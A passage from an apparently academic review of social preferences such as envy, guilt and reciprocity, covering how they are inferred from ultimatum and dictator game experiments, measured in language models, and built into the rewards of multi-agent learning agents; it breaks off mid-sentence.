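Participants first responded for themselves to ultimatum offers of between 10 and 90 cents out of a dollar. They then accepted or refused offers on behalf of another person, called the Teacher, and after each decision they saw what the Teacher would have preferred. For half of the participants, the Teacher usually refused offers that left the Teacher with less than the proposer. For the other half, the Teacher also refused offers that left the Teacher with more. Finally, participants responded for themselves again.

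The researchers compared seven models of how participants learned. In the best-fitting model, participants inferred the Teacher's envy (α) and guilt (β) by working out which values would lead to each response. If the Teacher refuses 30 cents when the proposer keeps 70, the Fehr–Schmidt function implies that 30 − 40α is negative, so α is above 0.75. If the Teacher refuses 70 cents when the proposer keeps 30, then 70 − 40β is negative, so β is above 1.75. Models in which participants only learned the right response to each offer fitted less well.

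The inferred values also apply to offers that participants have never seen the Teacher judge. A Teacher with a β above 1.75 would also refuse 90 cents, since that requires only a β above 1.125. In the second experiment, participants received no feedback on the most unequal offers but still extended the Teacher's preferences to them.

Participants also adopted their Teacher's preferences. In the first experiment, those whose Teacher disliked being ahead became more willing to refuse generous offers. Their refusal rate rose by 10 percentage points more than the other group's for offers of 70 cents, and by 15 points more for offers of 90 cents. In the second experiment, where participants had seen no feedback on 90-cent offers, the difference for those offers was 12 points. A learner that treats someone's preferences as fixed would miss such changes.

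The journal *eLife* called the evidence "incomplete". Its reviewers were concerned that the groups might differ because watching a more selfish Teacher had made people feel less guilty, and the study had no neutral Teacher for comparison. It is also unclear what preferences the Teacher's refusals showed. Anger can't explain refusing a generous offer, so these refusals help to isolate a dislike of inequality. But they require a β above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out as implausible. The Teacher also rated these offers as unfair, so participants may have learned a rule that unequal splits are wrong. None of the seven models included such a rule or the proposer's intentions.

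### Missing motives

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis focus mainly on the premise that the candidates include the true function. They had 73 students play many small dictator games. In each game, one student chose between two divisions of points. Each division gave each player a random number of points from 1 to 5, allowing 625 different games. The other student could only predict the choice privately. Students took turns in the roles and gave about 120 responses each.

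Stanley and colleagues fitted 526 utility functions to these responses and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that improves with fit and worsens with extra parameters. A BIC difference of 10 usually counts as decisive. The best function had separate terms for the student's own payoff, the other's payoff (altruism), envy and guilt, and three exponents that let these concerns grow faster or slower than the payoffs. The original Fehr–Schmidt function ranked 292nd. Removing altruism from the best function worsened its score by about 442 points, and merging envy with guilt worsened it by about 233.

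An example without the exponents shows how leaving out altruism can lead to wrong estimates. Suppose a woman's utility is 0.8 × own payoff + 0.2 × other's payoff, so she doesn't care about inequality. A learner with only the Fehr–Schmidt function would estimate a β of 0.2 and an α of −0.2 for her, and the positive β would wrongly imply that she feels guilt. If the learner also required α to be at least zero, as Fehr and Schmidt do, it would estimate that she puts no weight on the payoffs of people richer than herself. It would then fail to help her do a favour for a richer friend.

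Adding an altruism term creates another problem, because without exponents it makes the parameters interchangeable. Consider two people with these utilities:

- 0.8 × own payoff + 0.2 × other's payoff − 0.2 × the gap when behind
- 1 × own payoff − 0.2 × the gap when ahead

Suppose one person is altruistic and envious, and another feels only guilt. Their utility functions can still be identical, with each equal to 0.8 × own payoff + 0.2 × other's payoff when that person is ahead and to own payoff alone when behind. The two people would then make the same choice in every two-player game these functions describe. Splitting the inequality term into envy and guilt is therefore not enough to identify each parameter if the function has no exponents, although Stanley and colleagues suggest that it is.

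The evidence for a separate altruism term must therefore come from the exponents, which are hard to estimate. When Stanley and colleagues simulated students with known parameters, the true and estimated values correlated at 0.86 for altruism, 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for guilt, but only 0.37 for the exponent on inequality. They also compared an envious agent with a guilty one, both without exponents. As the example above would suggest, the guilty agent fitted the students better when the researchers assumed low altruism and high self-interest, and the envious agent fitted better when they assumed the reverse.

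This makes some of their findings less certain. Average guilt was 0.26 and average envy 0.02, the reverse of the order Fehr and Schmidt assumed. About a third of students had a negative altruism parameter, which Stanley and colleagues read as a sign of spite. But a student with negative altruism and enough guilt would still give up points to help someone poorer. The students knew they might meet the same partner again, so some of their apparent kindness or spite may have been strategic, as Stanley and colleagues acknowledge.

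A single function may not suit everyone either. When the analysis allowed two functions, the second, which measured payoffs as gains and losses relative to the midpoint of 3, fitted 37 of the 73 students better.

Adding more candidates only partly solves the problem, because a flexible function can imitate a simpler one. In a simulation of choices between lotteries, Cueva generated data from one theory and tested whether standard criteria would select it over a more flexible rival with the same number of parameters. BIC selected the true theory only 48% of the time. Stanley and colleagues checked for this problem by generating data from their best function, and BIC recovered that function with as many games as their students had played.

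### Beliefs and options not taken

Inequity aversion is easier to infer than intention-based reciprocity because it depends on payoffs, which an observer can often see. Intention-based reciprocity also depends on what the proposer could have offered and on what the responder believes about the proposer.

A reward function defined on outcomes implies the same refusal rate in each of Falk and colleagues' mini-ultimatum games. The actual rate was 44% when the proposer could have offered an equal split and 9% when he could have kept everything. Under the softmax rule, an outcome-based learner could match both rates only by assuming that people are about ten times as noisy in the first case, so it would mistake angry refusals for random errors.

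The obvious fix is to make the reward also depend on the other offers the proposer could have made. But if offers are whole dollar amounts from 0 to 10, there are more than 11,000 combinations of an offer and its available alternatives. A learner that stored a separate reward for each combination could record people's choices but could not predict them for combinations it had not seen. To generalise, it needs a theory of which alternatives make an offer unkind, and the models of reciprocity disagree about that.

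Even a complete list of the offers the proposer could have made would not reveal the responder's beliefs. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, Y measures how much someone cares about reciprocity. If a responder refuses 8/2 when the proposer could have offered 5/5, her Y must be above 0.17 if she thinks he expected her to accept, but only above 0.10 if she thinks he expected her to refuse. In the Fehr–Schmidt function, the same refusal means her α is above 1/3 whatever she believes. Rawat and Rust accordingly describe structural econometrics as an attempt to infer people's beliefs along with their preferences.

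A responder who mistakenly thinks that the proposer could have offered half will act like one who is right about it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a related result about people who learn which options work by trying them. Suppose a user counts 90% of good results as good, but also 30% of bad ones. An option that works half the time will seem to work 60% of the time, and she will use it as an unbiased user would use one that really works 60% of the time. For every user with this type of bias, there is another world in which an unbiased user would behave identically. An observer that sees only her actions can't tell which world she is in, however long it watches.

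### Designs that separate the motives

Unlike passive observers, experimenters can change one feature of a situation and keep the rest the same. They can separate concern for intentions from concern for outcomes by varying the proposer's alternatives while keeping the offer fixed. Bruhin and colleagues similarly offered subjects the same choices after kind and unkind treatment.

Varying the payoffs helps to separate the distributional motives. In a dictator game with a fixed sum, altruism and guilt look the same because, until the split is equal, each dollar the dictator gives both helps the other person and reduces the gap between them. Choices in which the dictator is behind show whether she still wants to help someone who has more than she does. Games with a passive partner, like those of Stanley and colleagues, also rule out retaliation within a round.

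Asking people what they expect, as Miettinen and colleagues did in the prisoner's dilemma, helps separate their beliefs from their preferences. When Stanley and colleagues asked for predictions as well as choices, students expected others to be more envious than guilty, but the choosers appeared to be more guilty than envious. Inferring beliefs from the students' own choices would have missed this difference. To study reciprocity, an experimenter would also need to ask what the responder thinks the proposer expected of her.

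One-shot anonymous play removes the chance to build a reputation. If a player still refuses 2 dollars from a stranger who will never learn her identity, she isn't trying to get better offers later, though she may be following a norm. Comprehension questions and computer partners help detect mistakes, although the dispute over public-goods games suggests passing one quiz doesn't prove that someone understands the incentives.

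An AI assistant will rarely see people in such conditions. It will mostly see a person deal with colleagues, relatives and shopkeepers she will meet again, and it often won't know what else the other party could have offered her. When she turns down a bad deal, the assistant could ask whether she would have accepted it from someone who had nothing better to offer. If she can answer accurately, her answer could reveal more about her motive than watching her turn down ten more bad deals.

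## Fairness and punishment in systems trained on human data

Researchers first trained a machine on people's social preferences more than twenty years ago. Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, built a program that learned from records of people bargaining and then bargained with others. Language models have since learned patterns of sharing and punishing from text, without anyone estimating a utility function for them.

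### Social weights learned from play

In Gal and colleagues' game, two players try to cross a small board of coloured squares, and each step uses up a tile of the matching colour. A player scores 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each unused tile, and loses 10 for each square she is short of the goal. One player can propose a single exchange of tiles. If the other refuses, both keep the tiles they started with.

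The program used four quantities to estimate the probability that a responder would accept: her own gain, the two players' combined gain, how far ahead of the proposer she would finish, and how much more than the proposer she would gain. It learned a weight for each from 192 games among 32 people. Like Bruhin and colleagues later in Zurich, the researchers assumed that responders fell into a few types, and they settled on two. Both types put a large weight on the combined gain. One also cared about finishing ahead of the proposer, and the other about gaining more than the proposer from the exchange.

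The individual weights are hard to interpret because the fourth quantity equals twice the first minus the second. Apart from the effects of rescaling, the program could shift weight among these three quantities and predict the same answers, so a large weight on the combined gain is weak evidence of altruism.

The program could still bargain well without getting the motives right. It calculated its expected score for every possible exchange, given the chance of a refusal, and proposed the one with the highest score. In 21 new games against people who thought they were playing a person, it earned 2,880 points. Human proposers earned 2,440 in the same games, and a program that assumed responders were selfish earned 2,100.

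In one game, the proposer would have had 75 points and the responder 150 without an exchange. The program that assumed selfishness proposed 180 for itself and 155 for the responder, who gave up 5 points by refusing. Gal and colleagues' program proposed 170 each, and its responder accepted. Its objective did not reward fairness, and it made the equal offer because it predicted that people would be more likely to accept it.

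In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted a program to act on the preferences it learned. They recruited 300 US residents, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player had 60 seconds to cook onion soup in one half of a kitchen. The participant's onions were close to the stove. The other player, secretly a bot, had further to walk and called for help. Passing the bot an onion left the participant less time to cook. In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14.

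The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a separate reward function to each group. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment of play, using 18 numbers describing the kitchen, such as where the player stood and who was holding an onion. The agent trained on data from Latino participants valued sharing more relative to cooking, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts.

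To test whether this carried over to a different task, the researchers gave each agent a balance of money and a poorer partner. Both had random expenses, and at each of 100 steps the agent could keep its money or donate one unit. Each agent received a reward of 1 for having money itself and a smaller reward if its partner had money. The smaller reward was 0.27 for the agent trained on data from Latino participants and 0.08 for the agent trained on data from White participants. The agent trained on data from Latino participants donated more often.

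This transfer is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers decided by hand that "the other agent has an onion" in the kitchen corresponded to "the other agent has money" in the new task, so the agent did not have to discover what the two situations had in common. Its reward also depended only on whether each balance was above zero, so a large gap between the balances did not lower it. Nobody has yet checked whether Latino and White people differ in the donation task.

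Culture also may not explain the difference between the groups. Sharing varied much more within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21) than between them (a gap of 0.10). About 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants, and Oliveira and colleagues note that gender may have affected sharing. Participants earned the same pay however many soups they delivered.

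Participants also showed reciprocity, but the program could not have learned it. In the second round, they moved to the harder side of the kitchen, where a bot helped half of them and ignored the rest. When they returned to the easier side, those who had received help shared significantly more than before, while the others shared about as much as they had in the first round. The program trained only on the first round, and none of its 18 inputs recorded how a partner had behaved earlier, so it assigned the same reward to sharing with a generous partner as with a selfish one.

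Altruism was easier to learn than reciprocity because the relevant facts were visible in the kitchen when participants chose. Even data from the third round would leave some doubt about reciprocity, since a participant who shared after receiving onions may have been returning the favour or may have concluded that sharing was normal in this game.

### Language models as dictators

A language model learns to predict text, and developers then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. Researchers can give it a dictator game and fit a utility function to its replies, as they would with a student. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI. Far stronger models have since replaced them.

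Most models offered close to half of the money. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt function with softmax errors and concluded that most of the models disliked inequality more than people typically do. They report their estimates as logarithms and swap the usual Greek letters. On the original scale, their estimates of guilt range from about 1.5 to 3.7 across the fitted models other than Maverick, compared with an average of 0.331 in Nunnari and Pozzi's pooled human data. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out values above 1 as implausible.

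But these choices can't establish the sizes of guilt and envy. In this model, the probability of each offer depends only on how quickly utility falls, relative to the noise λ, as the offer moves away from half. That rate is proportional to (2 × guilt − 1)/λ for offers below half and to (2 × envy + 1)/λ for offers above half. Cook and colleagues estimated three numbers from these two quantities, so many combinations fit equally well. For Mistral v0.3, they estimated a guilt of 1.81, an envy of 1.66 and a noise of 0.34. A guilt of 0.89, an envy of 0.14 and a noise of 0.10 would give each offer the same probability as those estimates do, apart from rounding.

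The equal offers suggest that guilt is above 0.5 in most of these models, which is higher than the human average. They are also compatible with no envy, because even a selfish dictator has no reason to give away more than half. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines several tests, including allocations that leave the model with more or less than the other player, to estimate altruism, dislike of inequality and random error together.

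Estimates from the ultimatum game have problems too. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates Gemma's guilt parameter at 0.542 and its envy parameter at 0.454. The paper describes this envy as substantially lower than in people, but it is close to the pooled human average of 0.467. Yet Gemma accepted any positive offer, which implies an envy parameter near zero. A guilt parameter of 0.542 also implies that a dictator would give half, but Gemma 3 gave nothing when Cook and colleagues tested it.

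### Punishment and envy

Language models can harshly punish unequal splits that don't affect them. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared 1,017 people with four models, GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all since superseded. They ran each model 1,017 times, each time with a description of one of the human participants. An observer with 10 points saw one player divide 30 points with another, in splits ranging from 15:15 to 20:10. The observer could then pay between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's payoff to zero, which gained the other player nothing.

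All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If a person punished half the time, odds 12 times as high would mean punishing about 92% of the time. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models punished much more at a 16:14 split than at 15:15, and their punishment stayed high as the split became more unequal. They generally responded less to cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

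Inequity aversion, as Fehr and Schmidt define it, can't explain that jump, because an observer doesn't mind inequality between the other two players. If punishing is free, it changes her utility by 2.5α − 5β after a 15:15 split and by 3α − 5β after a 16:14 split, which is only slightly different. The models' choices seem to fit a rule of punishing any unequal split better.

Asking a model to rate its feelings about the split generally made it punish more, as it did with people. Liu and colleagues infer that emotion-like states guide the decision, and that patterns in the training text can't explain the link. The second claim seems too strong, because stories and psychology papers connect anger with punishment. A question about feelings could therefore make a punitive answer more likely even if the model has no emotion-like state.

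Punishment tends to sustain cooperation in human groups, but heavy punishment doesn't have this effect among language model agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) put groups of agents from 11 models into public-goods games. When agents could pay to punish each other, they did so in a median of 97% of runs, and contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Two small Qwen models never punished, and their contributions didn't change. With only 11 models, it is hard to tell whether punishment reduced contributions or falling contributions provoked punishment.

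A model that punishes in games may not punish elsewhere. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), language models judged patients' responsibility for harmful behaviour much as people did, but did not act on those judgements in healthcare decisions.

Models also sometimes give up points to keep a rival from getting ahead. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) had eight models choose among four ways of dividing points between themselves and another model. They included GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, which newer models have since replaced. After choosing, each model was told whether it was ahead or behind, then what its rival had supposedly chosen, and could change its answer after each disclosure.

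In one choice, a model could take 5 points and give its rival 7, or take 4 and give its rival 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose the second option. Claude called this a positive-sum outcome in its explanation, but it gave Claude one point less and its rival five less than the first option. A selfish or altruistic player would have taken the first option. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, the second option is better only if α exceeds β by more than 0.5.

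But these choices may not reflect envy. The instructions described a scored evaluation against another model, so a model could have thought the goal was to outscore its opponent. Ramamoorthy and colleagues' labels are also inconsistent. They describe Mistral Small 3.2 as cooperative, although it reliably chose the same option as Claude. Their "self-first" score also rises when a model takes fewer points for itself. Their clearest example of spite is a Qwen model that gave up four points to lower its rival's score, but it did so after seeing the rival make an aggressive move, so this could equally be negative reciprocity.

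### Preference, imitation or prompt

A model with a stable preference about payoffs shouldn't change its choices much when only the wording changes. Cook and colleagues tested this by asking models either to advise the dictator or to play as the dictator. Llama 4 Scout recommended giving about 1% as an adviser but gave about 46% as a player. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended about 6% as an adviser but gave 29% or 51% as a player, depending on whether the instructions used the first or third person. The adviser's answers may be reasonable, since an adviser might put the client's interests first. The difference between 29% and 51% is harder to justify, because the role and payoffs were the same.

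The researchers also disguised the dictator game as a currency trade, in which a trader could sell a position at a discount or close it at the full market price. A discount is a gift to the buyer, so the payoffs had the same structure. Both Llama 4 models now offered no discount, and other models also moved towards zero. A utility function fitted to one description can therefore fail badly on another with the same payoffs. This doesn't prove that the models have no preferences, since people may also be less generous in a market than when sharing a windfall.

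Invented biographies had less effect. Cook and colleagues gave the models descriptions of 60 fictional people and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The assigned biography explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for every other model tested. Personas had a larger effect in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), which paired agents built on Llama-3.3-70B with different attitudes to risk. The average weight on the partner's payoff was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for people, but it was zero when a risk-seeking agent met a neutral one and 0.39 when a risk-averse agent met a neutral one. The instructions about risk apparently changed how much weight the agents gave to each other's payoffs, at least as estimated by the fitted function.

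The evidence on stakes is mixed. The size of the pot barely affected the dictators in Cook and colleagues' study. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that models' choices in the ultimatum game were predictable from the stakes and whether the other player was a human or an AI. Proposers gave up a larger share of the total payoff when the responder was human, and some models offered more than half. The models' explanations for the seemingly altruistic offers referred to the risk of refusal. People almost always accept half, so expecting them to refuse it would be a poor forecast of human behaviour.

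A proposer worried about refusals should offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), only five of the ten models tested did so. Microsoft's Phi 4, tested by Cook and colleagues, seems to have confused the two games. It justified a 40% gift by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%, although a refusal in their dictator game would have left it with everything.

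Phi 4's answer suggests that models draw on accounts of experiments in their training data. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) raises the same possibility for its finding that most models refused unfair offers more often after prompts that induced sadness or disgust, as people do in published studies. But the models' behaviour also differs from people's. In dictator games, people give about 28% on average, and most of these models gave more. In the public-goods games without punishment, contributions rose over time in seven of the 11 models and fell in only one, whereas people's usually fall. Training on human feedback may explain part of the gap, because it rewards answers that people approve of, and people may approve of more generosity than they practise.

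Models' self-reports are a poor substitute for observing their choices. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) asked 24 models to rate their own altruism and then make a series of choices. On average, they rated themselves at 77.5% of the maximum and chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. The gap means little because the two percentages are on different scales. More importantly, models that rated themselves higher were not reliably more altruistic. The correlation was 0.36, which could be chance with 24 models.

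The best evidence that models learn something more general than a memorised answer comes from a study of one model's internal activity. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024 and has since superseded. In a dictator game, it gave away 46.4% of the money with neutral instructions, 49.1% when told to be generous and 22.1% when told to be selfish. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish instructions.

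They then changed those features but kept the instructions the same. Under the generous instructions, copying in the "selfish" values of 328 features associated with step-by-step reasoning lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with randomly chosen candidates lowered it by 0.6 points. Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences into a single direction and pushed the model's activity along it in other games. As an investor in the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money normally, 43.2% when pushed towards generosity and 2.8% when pushed the other way. Its answers to three reasoning puzzles barely changed.

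The same internal direction therefore affects sharing in several games, which a separate memorised answer for each game wouldn't explain. A tendency towards equal shares fits the results better than altruism does, because pushing the model towards generosity made it share more but also raised the lowest offer it would accept as a responder in the ultimatum game. An altruist would accept lower offers. The researchers found the direction by telling the model to be generous or selfish, so it may represent the idea of a generous person, which the model can use to play such a person.

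When payoffs are described the same way each time, many models choose consistently enough for economists to fit a preference to their choices. That preference doesn't reliably hold when the same payoffs are described differently, so it is a property of both the model and its instructions. Most of the tested models seem to have learned to divide things equally in situations that resemble sharing between people. They could therefore be fair in a familiar game and selfish in a financial negotiation, and testing them only with a dictator game would not reveal the difference.

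### Responses to a partner's intentions

Many models cooperate when a partner cooperates and stop after the partner defects. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports how often models cooperated after each kind of move by a partner. Newer versions have since replaced the four models below.

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
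|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 18.3% |

These models clearly responded to what their partners did, but the figures, like those from Miettinen and colleagues' experiment with people, don't show whether a player would accept a lower payoff to retaliate.

Models also disagree about when defection is justified. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) tested 21 models, and all but one generally approved of cooperating with people of good reputation and disapproved of defecting against them. The models differed over defecting against someone with a bad reputation. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which come from the same company, applied very different norms. Training on human text evidently doesn't produce a single view of retaliation, perhaps because people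 disagree about it too.

Some agents become more forgiving when they can tell a mistake from a hostile act. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), random errors sometimes changed an agent's intended move. Agents with a neutral persona returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9% of the time when they couldn't communicate and 22% when they could. Messages about a partner's next move made accidental defections easier to recognise. They also gave agents a reason to expect cooperation, so the increase may reflect better forecasts as well as a response to good intentions.

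Expectations of others are hard to separate from reciprocity in models, as in people. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measured how trustworthy 20 models expected others to be. GPT-4.1's expectations helped predict its own reciprocity in the trust game.

*Social Priors* (2026) comes closer to the experiments in which economists hold outcomes fixed and vary whether a person or chance produced them. The researchers trained some versions of a model to expect prosocial behaviour from users and others to expect antisocial behaviour. The antisocial versions sent less to people than the prosocial versions did, but not to a random device with the same record. A general reluctance to give or take risks doesn't explain this difference, because it would have reduced what they sent to the device too. But the antisocial versions also expected people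 to return less, so they may have sent less to protect their money rather than to punish anyone.

The mini-ultimatum games, which vary what else the proposer could have offered, would distinguish between these explanations better, because the responder moves last and has no return to predict. But researchers would have to disguise the games, since models' training data may describe how people played them.

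## Writing fairness into an AI's objective

The language models in these experiments learned to share and punish from text and feedback. A designer can instead write a value or rule directly into an AI's objective or instructions, which is called specification.

### The case for and against

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a designer who has an AI infer people's values must still choose its assumptions about how people err and what they might want. Writing down the values at least makes the choice visible. If a program contains a guilt parameter β of 0.3, anyone can work out that it will pay up to 43 cents to give a poorer person a dollar, and can object to that. Finding the equivalent tradeoff in the neural network that Oliveira and colleagues trained on onion-sharing requires experiments.

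A designer can also leave a motive out of the assistant's objective. An assistant that attributed a user's refusal to envy could spend her money to block a colleague's windfall. The designer can prevent this by setting envy to zero in the objective, and the assistant can still use a positive α to predict what she will refuse.

One objection is that the formula may be wrong. The Fehr–Schmidt function ignores effort and intentions, so an AI that maximised it would too. An AI that learns its weights from people's choices may correct a wrong weight after seeing more of them, but a weight written in by hand stays wrong until somebody changes it.

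The parameters also differ between people. Some of the Zurich students were far more generous than others, and a minority would pay to take money from someone richer, so any single value misrepresents most of them. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, even a small change in β, from 0.49 to 0.51, switches a player in the dictator game from keeping everything to giving half. Whoever sets β for an AI system makes that choice for everyone the system deals with.

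### Envy and guilt as rewards

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave the Fehr–Schmidt function to artificial agents that learned by trial and error. The original function compares final payoffs, but these agents earned rewards at different moments over 1,000 steps. The researchers therefore gave each agent a running total that faded over time:

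new total = d × old total + latest reward,

where d is a number below 1. At each step, an agent received its ordinary reward minus the usual envy and guilt penalties, calculated from these totals.

Groups of five agents played two games on a grid, and each agent saw only the area around itself. In both games, an apple was worth 1 point, and an agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

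In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate river is clean enough, and waste keeps building up in the river. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent would rather eat while others clean. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped of all its apples never recovers. Each agent is tempted to eat quickly, but if they all do, the food runs out. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

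Guilt solved the dilemma in Cleanup. When all five agents in a group disliked being ahead, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. An agent with more apples than the others could reduce its guilt penalty fastest by cleaning, since this produced apples for them. But guilt worked only if most of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, since fining an agent that doesn't clean does little to make cleaning attractive.

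In Harvest the results were reversed. Guilt helped only slightly, but envy helped a lot, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined others that ate too fast, and they learned to hold back. The group lost a great deal to fines along the way, much as people do in experiments with costly punishment.

Both motives seem to have worked by making agents face the consequences of their actions sooner. An agent that overeats suffers from the empty field only much later, so the connection is hard to learn, whereas the guilt or the fine arrives at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, the benefit disappeared. This explains why these preferences helped the agents learn, but it doesn't show whether they are good values to have.

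The strongest results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05, which the researchers found by trying many values. These numbers can't be compared directly with the human averages, because the penalty applied again at every step. For example, suppose d is 0.95 and an agent eats one apple when no one is ahead. Its lead starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% per step, so the lead adds up to 20 over time. The total penalty is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which cancels the reward from the apple. A small parameter can therefore produce a strong preference, and someone who reads its value in the code may still misjudge its effect.

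The envious agents also reduced inequality by making better-off players worse off. In a simpler game, a player with half as many apples as its neighbour could press a button that destroyed the neighbour's uneaten apples. Envious agents pressed it, but selfish agents never did because they gained nothing from it.

### Equal for whom

Hughes and colleagues' agents all had the same abilities, so a difference in rewards usually meant that one was cooperating more than another. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, show what can go wrong when agents differ. In one of their examples, two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate with the other. The second has a previous conviction, which adds five years to any sentence he or she receives. The table gives both sentences in years, starting with the first prisoner's.

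| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 1, 6 | 3, 5 |
| First defects | 0, 8 | 2, 7 |

Without the extra five years, two prisoners with a guilt parameter β above 1/3 could both cooperate. With the extra years, the second prisoner serves the longer sentence in every outcome, so guilt never affects him. If the first cooperates, defecting shortens the second's sentence by a year and narrows the gap from five years to two, so envy gives him a further reason to defect. The first prisoner, if his β is above 1/3, cooperates anyway and serves three years, so the guilt that was supposed to protect cooperation benefits the prisoner who defects.

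Demir and colleagues fix this by measuring each agent's reward on its own scale, from the worst it has experienced to the best. Mutual cooperation then scores 0.67 for both prisoners, so neither is behind the other. Demir and colleagues also give the social term more weight for agents with more influence over the environment. In their asymmetric versions of these games, agents learned to cooperate faster than with the earlier methods.

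But the rescaling treats a person serving six years as exactly as well off as a person serving one. That is reasonable for judging who cooperated but rather odd for judging who needs help, because someone with few opportunities would count as doing well whenever he came close to the best outcome available to him, however poor. The designer still has to decide which inequalities matter.

Another option is a function that leaves out envy altogether. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* uses

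U = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a measures selfishness and ρ is at most 1. When ρ is 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls, the smaller payoff counts for more. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −1, 5 points each are worth 5, while a split of 9 and 1 is worth only 1.8. Yet 5 for the agent and 9 for the other is worth about 6.4, so the agent would welcome the other's gain, whereas an envious Fehr–Schmidt agent would want to block it. The agents applied this function to the rewards they expected in future instead of those already collected. In Cleanup and Harvest they earned more in total than inequity-averse agents and shared it more equally.

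Most of these agents could see how much reward the others were getting, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. Demir and colleagues also built a version that relies on local feedback instead of direct access to other agents' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) withheld the others' rewards too. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then used that prediction to estimate what it would have earned in the others' place. During training, it could still see what the others observed and did.

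In a five-agent version of Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that estimated rewards this way produced more than those that saw the true rewards, and their poorest member earned more than twice as much. The researchers think the true rewards were misleading because an agent that has just eaten seems much better off than a cleaner, even though the cleaner's work will soon give it apples to eat. Agents with strong guilt stopped eating. But the successful agents also estimated what each agent could expect to earn next. That forecast may account for much of the improvement, and it needn't depend on hiding the true rewards. The same forecast caused inequity aversion to fail when agents could see only part of the map.

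Their results also show that judging groups by total output can favor a very unequal one. The most productive group, whose members were purely benevolent and saw each other's true rewards, collected 1,530 apples. Its two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The inequity-averse agents that estimated rewards collected about 12% less but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

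Envy led to much worse results in a seven-agent version of Harvest than it had in 2018, when Hughes and colleagues found that it made a similar game sustainable. Inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fined one another, and their combined score averaged −1,935. The two studies used different numbers of agents and different learning methods, so neither result refutes the other, but a written preference evidently doesn't determine behaviour on its own.

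In another test, Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents and 1 point to the rest. Those two ate about as many apples as the others, so they each got about twice the reward. None of the methods divided apples according to how much each agent valued them. An AI that judges people's situations by what it would want itself also overlooks differences in what they value, even if its fairness formula is exactly right.

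### Reciprocity as a strategy

The models above leave out reciprocity because they depend only on who has more. Researchers have usually programmed reciprocity as a rule for choosing between ways of behaving. The best-known rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It works in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each move is clearly cooperation or defection, but single steps in a game like Harvest can't be classified that way.

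Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, solved this by training two complete ways of playing. One maximises the two players' combined reward, and the other maximises only the player's own. During play, the agent starts with the cooperative version and keeps an account of its partner's behaviour:

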